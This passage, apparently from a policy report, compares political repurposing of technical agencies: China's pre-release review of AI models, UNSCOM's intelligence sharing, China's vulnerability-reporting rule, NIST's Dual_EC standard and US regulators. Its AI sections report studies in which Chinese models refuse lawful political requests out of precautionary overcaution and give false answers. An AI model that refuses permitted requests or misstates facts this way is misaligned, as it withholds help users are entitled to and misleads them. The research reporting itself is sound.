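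By then the Post Office had found a simpler method. When *The Masses* submitted its September issue, officials withdrew its second-class rate on the grounds that it had missed August and so no longer came out regularly. It had missed August because they had refused to mail that issue. The magazine closed at the end of the year. In the first year of the Act, about 75 publications lost their mailing rights or kept them only by promising to print nothing more about the war.

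This was repurposing, even though Congress had authorised part of it. Officials did much of the damage with a rule about publication schedules that had nothing to do with the war. The courts narrowed such powers slowly. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about *Esquire* that the postmaster general could not withdraw a magazine's second-class postal rate because he thought the magazine did nothing for the public good. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required state film boards that wanted to ban a film to go to court promptly and prove their case. The publisher of *The Masses*, by contrast, had to bring the suit itself, and the August issue went out of date in the meantime.

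### China's review of AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the clearest working example of a regulator with pre-release access to AI models. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and it was already policing what internet companies allowed online. Its AI reviews extend that job to a new product, so they are useful as evidence of how pre-release review works, not of how a technical agency is repurposed for political control.

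In July 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The government's reasons, given in Article 1 and translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, are to promote the healthy development of the technology, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations.

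Article 4 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The political scientists Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the article forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also requires providers to respect other people's health, privacy and reputation, and to make their output more accurate.

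Article 17 requires providers to complete a security assessment and file with the CAC before release if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That covers almost any public chatbot. The criterion is political because it is based on a service's possible influence on opinion rather than its danger to health or property.

A provider first tests its own service. It then files the service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China and, separately, the underlying algorithm with the central office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An app that only calls a model already on the national list needs only a local registration. Services must display their filing or registration numbers to users (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service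 information*, 2026). In Beijing, officials had cut the average filing time to two months by February 2026 and were offering companies one-on-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

The regulator also runs its own checks. A Carnegie Endowment study quoted by Pan and Xu found that CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. One AI company in Hangzhou had the same difficulty as the publisher of *The Masses*. An employee told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first review without learning exactly why, and had to ask other firms and guess what to change.

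The number of services that have completed the procedure grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 it was 1,245, with another 955 apps and functions on the local registers (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The procedure has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing AI products. But these figures leave out applicants who failed or gave up, and they don't show what the successful ones removed from their models to pass.

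### One list for politics and safety

Since November 2025, providers have had a national standard to test against. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
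| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, invasion of privacy, defamation | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers in, for example, medical services | 20 |

The first group closely resembles Glavlit's founding decree, which also put agitation against the state, secrets, false information and pornography in one list.

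The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check the model's answers by hand, then do the same with software. An answer passes if it contains none of the risks, and at least 90% must pass.

The pass rate covers the whole list, so it is a poor measure of any one risk. The first group must supply at least 400 of the 2,000 questions. In a sample of 1,000 with the same proportions, about 200 questions would come from that group, and the model could fail up to 100 questions overall and still pass. Those failures could include half of the first group's questions, if the model made no other mistakes. The model could instead fail every question on privacy and pass, since there might be only ten.

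Two further tests measure refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse every question about China, and the model has to discuss the country without producing anything on the list of risks.

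The standard also covers training and use. Developers may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which means mainly the risks in the first four groups. Providers must screen what users type and warn them that repeatedly entering forbidden material will lead to suspension. When a model runs on the phone itself, the software must keep safety logs that the phone can upload or export. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which published the English translation, questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements in such a competitive industry.

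### Tests for ordinary harms

Safety regulators anywhere would recognise much of the standard. Providers must inspect models for backdoors, hidden flaws that let an attacker control a model's behaviour, and get people's consent before training on their personal information. They must also let parents limit children's use and add protections when a model gives medical or psychological advice. Even the first group of risks includes terrorism and incitement to ethnic hatred, which many democracies also restrict.

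The CAC has kept adding rules of this kind. In April 2026, it and four other departments issued measures on AI services that imitate human companions. The measures bar providers from passing users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The agency's stated aim of protecting people is therefore more than a pretext.

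The same system also enforces political censorship, however. Pan and Xu describe a 2025 enforcement campaign during which the CAC reported that two companies had become more accurate at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". A user who sees a filing number knows that the service passed, but not whether reviewers were more concerned with protecting children or with censoring discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The public notices give no test scores, so outsiders also cannot tell how well the approved services perform on privacy or medical accuracy.

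### What the models refuse

Outsiders can still test the finished models. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others from 2023 and 2025, in most cases asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the topics from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused from 10% of the questions (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan), with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the other models refused more than 2.8%.

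The models also left out facts or gave false ones. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the system that blocks foreign sites. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes about subjects that the models' training data barely covered. But a false answer may mislead a user more than a refusal, because the user has no sign that anything is missing.

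These questions were deliberately sensitive, so the refusal rates do not reflect everyday use. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) covered a broader range of social issues from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of prompts in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were most often on sensitive topics about China.

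Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. A model that was merely cautious about politics should have treated all three alike.

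| Share of requests refused, in English | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The researchers also varied whether a request involved mobilising other people and whether it supported the government. Chinese models refused 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 59.7% of those that involved mobilising people. They refused more than half of the mobilising requests even when those requests supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media had similarly found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilise people.

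The models allowed less criticism than those censors did. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, the three that completed the task labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so the refusals were not caused by confusing criticism with organising. One explanation the researchers consider is that developers make their models refuse too much as a precaution, because the regulator may punish them for an answer that should not have appeared. Soviet editors had a similar reason to cut too much.

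Counting refusals in English also misses part of the restriction. In Chinese, the models more often avoided the request without outright refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. By a preliminary count, such deflections made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Partly for this reason, the gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was smaller in Chinese, at about 20 percentage points, than in English, at 62.

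### Regulation or training data?

None of these figures proves that the CAC's review caused the refusals. Decades of censorship have shaped the Chinese text that models learn from, and this can affect even models that the Chinese government does not regulate. Waight and colleagues (2026) traced such an effect to state-coordinated media in the training data. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that researchers had found GPT-4o and Claude Opus giving more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

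Pan and Xu tested whether training data could explain the whole difference. If Chinese-language text were the main cause, a model's refusals should depend heavily on the language of the question. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. A general lack of skill or money among Chinese developers would have affected harmless questions too, but the two groups of models were much closer on the 30 least sensitive topics.

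The timing of releases is weaker evidence. ChatGLM had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models, and the version tested was released before the measures took effect in August 2023. But ChatGLM also came out of a university laboratory, which may explain its openness equally well, and one model is too few to separate the two explanations. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish a causal link between regulation and censorship.

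In Liu and colleagues' study, the US models also refused more often when a request concerned China, even though no Chinese regulator had approved them. Perhaps they had learned from their training data that organising a petition in China is dangerous for the organiser. If the same influence accounts for 23 points of the Chinese models' 62-point gap, other causes account for about 39. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether the influence is equally strong in both groups.

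The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that Chinese models are especially prone to refuse political requests of every kind. Liu and colleagues compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with other harmful requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and US models' refusal rates was 18.4 points larger for the political requests. But when they reassigned the eight models to the two groups in every possible way, 24% of the arrangements produced an increase at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the increase disappeared.

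Refusals can also have causes other than political control. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures, and some of the answers it counted as refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person. The study also found very high refusal rates in Russian for two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, so the pattern may not be limited to China or to its filing system.

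Regulation and training data can overlap as explanations for why a model avoids a subject, because China's standard requires developers to exclude certain sources and filter the rest. Comparing the same model before and after its developer prepared it for filing would help isolate the effect of the review, but outsiders can usually test only the released version.

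## What has happened when inspectors shared their access with intelligence services?

Weapons inspectors can enter military sites that foreigners could not otherwise see, and an office that collects reports of software flaws learns of them before the public does. Both kinds of access are useful to intelligence services. Technical bodies, in turn, often ask these services for help because they have skills the technical bodies lack.

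### Listening in on Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear part. The inspectors had the formal right to go anywhere at any time.

UNSCOM began without an approved budget and relied on governments for almost everything. A participant recalled in a United Nations oral history that Germany provided helicopters, Britain computers and France gas masks, and that governments also supplied and paid the professional staff. Experts were hard to find outside governments. Few people have ever produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and they come from very few countries, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that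 later replaced UNSCOM.

The inspectors also needed to know where to look, because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. Their success had always depended on intelligence such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992).

This help eventually included eavesdropping. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post account from January 1999. The Iraqi units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US Marine officer, asked Israeli intelligence for scanners that could record the units' messages. UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, approved the plan in 1996. Time reported that inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. Analysts in Israel, Britain and the United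 States decoded the recordings, some of which contained warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming. The decoded messages came too late to help with those inspections, but they showed Iraq's methods of concealment.

Ekeus saw the risk and told members of the Security Council in early 1997 that tracking the weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam Hussein.

In March 1998 the US government took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the messages by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping agency. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned only partial ones, and only UNSCOM's new head, Richard Butler, and his American deputy could see them. US officials said they passed on everything relevant to the inspectors' work. UNSCOM could not check this, and at one point its officials were so suspicious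 that the Americans arranged for them to inspect the raw material at NSA headquarters.

### What the US government admitted

The story broke on 6 January 1999, three weeks after American and British air strikes on Iraq. Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, cited American and UN sources who described an operation to track Saddam Hussein's movements under UN cover. Butler replied, "We have never conducted spying for anybody." A State Department spokesman said that, as far as he knew, the United States had never used its cooperation with the inspectors to gather intelligence aimed at weakening Iraq's government. Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that an operation meant to find weapons could still have produced intelligence that Washington used for other ends.

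Within two days, US officials had confirmed much of this. They said the United States had intercepted the messages to help UNSCOM, given UNSCOM the parts about weapons and kept other material. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that they defended this by saying that UN resolutions called for intelligence assistance and that Iraq was to blame for using the same units to guard its weapons and its president. News reports claimed that the information had helped the United States choose targets for the December air strikes. Officials said the material they kept had been little use against the Iraqi government.

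In March The Washington Post published a more serious allegation, which Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Unnamed US officials said American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. They said the antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops that had nothing to do with banned weapons, and that nobody had told UNSCOM about the antennas. A White House spokesman insisted that everything the United States did had supported UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had known, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Ekeus, Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, denied knowing of such an operation, which is consistent with the officials' account.

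Ritter went further, claiming that officers of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) on an inspection team might have organised a coup attempt in June 1996. He had resigned in August 1998 after falling out with Washington, and he did not offer proof of everything in his book. The radio interception has been officially admitted, but the evidence for the hidden antennas comes from anonymous officials, and the evidence for the coup story comes mainly from Ritter.

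### What it cost the mission

Inspections had already ended when the reports appeared. Iraq banned them in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, and the UN withdrew its staff just before the December air strikes. But the reports let Iraq cite American officials to support its long-standing accusation that UNSCOM was spying. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. In February 1999 Butler, who already had critics on the Security Council, announced that he would not seek another term.

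The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999, but Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002. UNMOVIC later found that Iraq had worked on banned missiles while inspectors were out of the country. The spying reports were only one cause of the delay, since the Council was also divided over sanctions and Iraq had its own reasons to keep inspectors away.

### How UNMOVIC tried to keep its distance

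The design of UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), drew on the advice of a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so insiders helped write the criticism of the old arrangements. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, the panel wanted staff to be international civil servants and the relationship with intelligence providers to be "one-way only".

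| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid almost all of them | The UN employed nearly all of them on its own contracts |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets until 1996, then a share of Iraq's oil revenue | Iraq's oil revenue from the start |
| Equipment | Governments lent much of it | UNMOVIC bought most of it |
| Intelligence | Inspectors received intelligence and also sent recordings to national services | Governments could give information but would get none back |

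These changes closed several of the routes described in the 1999 reports. An inspectorate that buys and runs its own camera links does not need another country's technicians to install them. An inspector on a UN contract no longer depends on a government for a salary, though the inspector could still secretly work for one.

Independence also made it harder for UNMOVIC to get skilled staff. Governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best experts, at least in the early years, but UNMOVIC had to recruit and train its own and kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff. Its field teams and report writers competed for the same few people. According to the Washington Institute, some Security Council members were also pressing UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, to leave out experienced arms control specialists to placate Iraq. A rule against spying by one government can therefore give others an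 excuse to exclude competent inspectors.

When UNMOVIC inspectors finally entered Iraq, they carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days, and Iraq did not block entry to any site. The Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* credits them with showing that Iraq had essentially disarmed. UNMOVIC found no weapons programme of the kind the American and British governments had alleged, and a US-led survey group that searched for more than six times as long could not overturn its conclusions. The United States had no timely and reliable intelligence about hidden weapons to give the inspectors.

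This record is good, but it does not show how much the reforms contributed. The American army gathering on Iraq's borders probably did more to secure access for inspectors than their UN employment contracts did. Saddam Hussein still accused the inspectors of intelligence work in January 2003. UNMOVIC also never had to find a large hidden arsenal without intelligence officers on loan from governments, because no such arsenal existed. Its correct findings did not prevent the invasion that March.

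### China's 48-hour rule

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, for example to break into a computer. Attackers prize a *zero-day*, a flaw that the program's maker does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. Makers usually issue a correction, called a patch, after they learn of a flaw, so a stock of flaws soon loses its value unless someone keeps adding to it.

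Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required companies doing business in China to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Yin and colleagues describe this duty as still in force in 2026. The rules also restrict researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists. Some of this has a good defensive purpose, since early publication helps criminals. The ministry also has a team that helps makers of mobile apps fix their products.

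Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study, used the regulations, membership lists and archived web pages to trace where the reports go. The industry ministry must pass them to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT. CNCERT has a database of its own, which it shares with partner organisations so that they can protect their customers. Those partners include:

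- the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service
- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American insurer Anthem
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence

A report can therefore reach the intelligence service after two transfers, each with a plausible defensive purpose. Cary told The World (2024) that an American equivalent would be to make companies report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency and then tell the CIA and the NSA to work with that agency on its database.

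Companies have reason to take the duty seriously. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company after it failed to tell the ministry about a severe flaw in the widely used Log4j software.

### Did the hackers benefit?

Cary and Del Rosso show that organisations with hacking missions have access to the reports. The evidence that these organisations use the reports is mostly indirect. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a "likely" cause, but Microsoft had less than a year of data.

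A second clue comes from CNCERT's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants. CNCERT published a few hundred flaws a year there from 2018 to 2020 and only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been passing reports to the manufacturers, the manufacturers would have issued patches and CNCERT would have published the flaws. One foreign company told the researchers that it reported its own flaws to the ministry but received no reports of flaws that others had found in its products. This suggests that the ministry was not passing reports to the companies that could fix the flaws, but it doesn't show that hackers were using the flaws.

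The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database of software flaws. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical evidence that the ministry was delaying publication of severe flaws so that hackers could use them first. The ministry then wiped the database's historical data from its website. This precedent makes it more believable that the Ministry of State Security would also exploit reports from the industry ministry.

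The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states flatly that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* says more cautiously that the rules, together with contests and contractors, "likely" sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws.

The caution is justified, because none of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack. Chinese hackers also have other sources of flaws. The intelligence service's own database has 151 partner companies, whose membership terms require them to submit a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year. Leaked chats from the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at a domestic hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The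 chats show that contractors wanted such flaws, but through a channel other than compulsory reports. More skilled hackers, or better detection by Microsoft, could also explain the rise in zero-days.

Cary and Del Rosso argue that organisations with offensive missions would be negligent not to use flaws they can already see. That is a reasonable inference, and hackers probably did benefit, though this is unproved. It is less clear that anyone repurposed the industry ministry. The police ministry helped write the regulations, which openly require the industry ministry to share its reports with the police, so this sharing was part of the arrangement from the beginning.

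### A random-number standard that few could trust

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes encryption standards. Federal agencies must follow them, and companies worldwide have adopted them because they trusted NIST's judgement.

Encryption depends on secret keys, and computers create those keys with random-number generators. Someone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, including one called Dual_EC that the NSA had contributed. Dual_EC uses two public values, which the NSA had also supplied. The generator should be secure if the values are picked at random, but whoever picks them can instead build in a secret relationship between them, known as a trapdoor, and use it to predict the output.

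People working on the standard knew of this possibility by 2005. NIST responded by adding a way to generate new values, but it still recommended the NSA's values, and products had to include them to receive official validation. In 2006 researchers found a separate defect, a bias that made the output less random than it should have been. The NSA said this did not need fixing, and NIST accepted that. The obvious remedy, discarding some of the output, would also have closed the possible trapdoor.

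In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents describing an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. NIST soon advised against using the Dual_EC algorithm and withdrew its support for it in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

NIST also asked for an external review. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes contributions from seven outside experts. One of them, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, judged it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but he had no proof. He also believed that NIST had acted in good faith. The record does show that NIST knew a trapdoor was possible and still deferred to the NSA.

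NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Dual_EC, on its staff at the time, and it was reluctant to change an algorithm that the Defense Department was already using. One NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether it thought there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have answered the second question without guessing at the NSA's intentions.

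The harm to users is hard to measure. FCW says the algorithm was not widely used because experts had long distrusted it, but more than fifty officially validated cryptographic modules included it, and some versions of a commercial encryption library used it by default. Felten warned that outsiders might also exploit such a weakness. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced one of the Dual_EC values.

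The review committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and develop its standards in the open. It said that NIST could still seek the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and, when necessary, reject it. It also told NIST's managers to ask for changes to the requirement to consult the NSA wherever that requirement hindered independent work.

NIST had already hired an elliptic-curve specialist, and it began requiring its standards to acknowledge all NSA contributions. NIST (2015) responded publicly to the recommendations, and later that year it reissued the standard without Dual_EC. It later chose its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers through an open international competition, though it was still legally required to consult the NSA.

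### Advice that inspectors cannot check

NIST could not simply have avoided the NSA, because the agency's advice had sometimes made standards stronger. In the 1970s, NIST's predecessor was preparing an encryption standard called DES, and the NSA helped change part of its design without explaining why. Outside experts suspected sabotage. Years later they discovered a new method of attack and realised that the change protected against it. But the NSA had also argued for a shorter key, which made DES weaker. People with less expertise than the NSA would have struggled to tell the good advice from the bad.

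UNSCOM had a similar problem with its partial transcripts, because only the agency that had removed material knew what was missing. Anyone assessing the NSA's role in US tests of AI models would have to consider the same risk. China's industry ministry shared its information under a regulation rather than in return for help, but it too draws on a limited pool of experts. Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso found on the ministry's membership lists, 48 also contribute to the intelligence service's database.

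Openness works better for checking mathematics than for inspecting weapons. NIST can publish a proposed algorithm and let cryptographers anywhere look for a trapdoor, so it does not have to rely on the NSA's word. UNMOVIC could not have published a defector's tip before an inspection without warning Iraq and endangering the defector. It could test a tip by going to the site, but it still depended on intelligence services to supply tips. In 2000 Blix said in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating Inspections* that his contacts with intelligence services had so far produced nothing significant.

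## Does this happen in established democracies?

The US Post Office drove *The Masses* out of business during World War I, and the Census Bureau handed over the names of Japanese Americans during World War II. Technical agencies in democracies have also faced political pressure, or accusations of political bias, outside such emergencies. In the United States, this has happened under both parties.

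### The fairness doctrine and right-wing radio

In the 1960s, American radio and television stations had to renew their licences with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) every three years. The FCC also enforced the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial public issues and give time to opposing views. In 1963 the FCC added that if a station broadcast one side of an issue, it had to let the other side answer even if nobody would pay for the time. Many small stations depended on selling airtime to conservative preachers and commentators, and each paid broadcast could now oblige them to give opponents free airtime.

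In 1963 a committee that the Kennedy White House had encouraged demanded free airtime to answer right-wing attacks on a nuclear test ban treaty. During the 1964 election, the Democratic National Committee paid for a similar campaign that obtained nearly 1,700 hours of free airtime. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, uncovered both campaigns in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976). Bill Ruder, who had been an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, told him that the plan was to "challenge and harass" right-wing broadcasters until they found it too expensive to continue.

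The party's role is well documented, but there is much less evidence that the White House told FCC commissioners how to rule. The commission mostly responded to complaints, and it defended the doctrine as protecting listeners' right to hear both sides. The Supreme Court unanimously accepted that defense in 1969. The case began when the journalist Fred Cook demanded free airtime from a small Pennsylvania station to answer a preacher's attack on him. The justices did not know that Cook had worked with the Democratic campaign. He denied that he had complained on its behalf. The FCC abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

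### Nixon and the Washington Post's stations

On 15 September 1972, while The Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Richard Nixon told his aides that the newspaper would have "damnable, damnable problems". He pointed out that its owner had a television station and would have to renew its licence. A White House tape recorded the conversation. Around the New Year, rival groups asked the FCC for the licences of the company's two Florida stations, in Jacksonville and Miami. One of the challengers had been a finance chairman of Nixon's Florida campaign.

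The publisher, Katharine Graham, wrote in *Personal History* (1997) that defending the licences cost more than a million dollars and that the company's share price fell by more than half, although the whole stock market also fell heavily in those years. The challengers said they were acting on their own, and no known document shows that the White House organised them. Nixon's intention is clear from the tape, but the FCC renewed both licences.

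### ABC's licences

In 2025 and 2026, the FCC's own chairman, Brendan Carr, put pressure on broadcasters. In July 2025 the commission approved the sale of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after the buyer promised to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias. Paramount had just paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit by President Donald Trump, but it said the payment was unrelated to the approval. That September, Carr objected to remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said. ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. Carr denied threatening the network's licences.

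In April 2026 he ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal early. Their licences had been due for renewal between 2028 and 2031, according to CBS News' *Disney and ABC sue FCC over early license renewals* (2026). Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) reports that the order came a day after Trump and his wife publicly called for ABC to fire Kimmel over another joke, and that it was the first of its kind for a major broadcaster in 50 years.

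Carr gave a different reason. The FCC was already investigating whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's parent company, discriminated by race, and he said Disney had been slow to hand over documents. In court, the government argued that it needed the renewal applications to get more information for that investigation (Jacobson, 2026, *FCC Pleads Again To Appeals Court To Toss ABC Lawsuit*). Carr also insisted that he had decided nothing about the licences (Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*).

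Judge Loren AliKhan, an appointee of President Joe Biden, rejected both arguments on 25 November 2026 and blocked the review. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) describes her reasoning. She found that Disney had answered every query in the diversity investigation, which undercut the official explanation. She also counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences. She held that even starting the review was unlawful if the motive was retaliation, because the risk of losing a licence would be enough to frighten an ordinary broadcaster.

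ABC's lawyers said this had already happened. They said *The View*, a daytime talk show, stopped inviting candidates in the months before the 2026 elections, and that Kimmel's interview with a Senate candidate went on YouTube instead of television. ABC is a party to the case, but the timing is consistent with its claims.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which means that ABC is likely to win but has not yet won. *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn) reports that AliKhan also refused to forbid the FCC from putting informal pressure on the network, because ABC had not specified what further threats it expected. The FCC called the decision wrong on the facts and the law. Carr said the agency would appeal, according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026).

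### Tea Party groups at the tax agency

Groups that want tax-exempt status apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), whose staff must judge how much of a group's work is political. In May 2013 the inspector general who oversees the agency reported that, from 2010, staff had singled out applications from groups with "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12" in their names, which were labels of a conservative movement opposed to President Barack Obama. Of the 298 cases staff had set aside as possibly political, 96 had such names. Some groups had waited more than three years for an answer, and staff had asked some for lists of their donors. The IRS apologised and its acting head resigned.

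Republicans suspected an order from the White House. IRS officials told the inspector general that nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2015 after finding mismanagement but no evidence of political motives. Republicans did not trust that conclusion, because the department was part of the same administration and IRS employees had erased backup tapes containing emails of the official in charge. The inspector general found no sign that the employees had erased them to hide evidence.

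In 2017 the inspector general reported that IRS staff had also looked for left-leaning names and themes, including "Progressive" and "Occupy", at various times since 2004. This weakens the theory that the IRS ran a campaign against conservatives, but it doesn't show that staff treated both sides equally. In a 2013 letter to Congress, the inspector general had reported that staff set aside six of the 20 applicants (30%) from 2010 to 2012 with "progress" or "progressive" in their names, but every applicant whose name included one of the three conservative labels. Later in 2017, the Trump administration settled lawsuits brought by hundreds of conservative groups.

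The groups were harmed, and their unequal treatment is documented. But there is no evidence so far that a ruler caused it, so it appears to have been a bad administrative shortcut rather than repurposing. Nixon did try to use the agency against his opponents, but his tax commissioner refused to act on the list.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Congress responded to Nixon's abuses by barring the IRS from sharing taxpayers' information with other agencies except under strict conditions. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement to use the exception for criminal investigations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) then asked for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people suspected of living in the country illegally. The IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses before a judge stopped the sharing in November 2025, according to *IRS under Trump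 unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026).

The law required ICE to supply each taxpayer's address before receiving any tax information, so that it could not use tax files simply to find people. The IRS implemented this requirement as a computer check for a five- or nine-digit number in the address field. The check accepted numbers that were not real ZIP codes, and nobody reviewed the requests individually.

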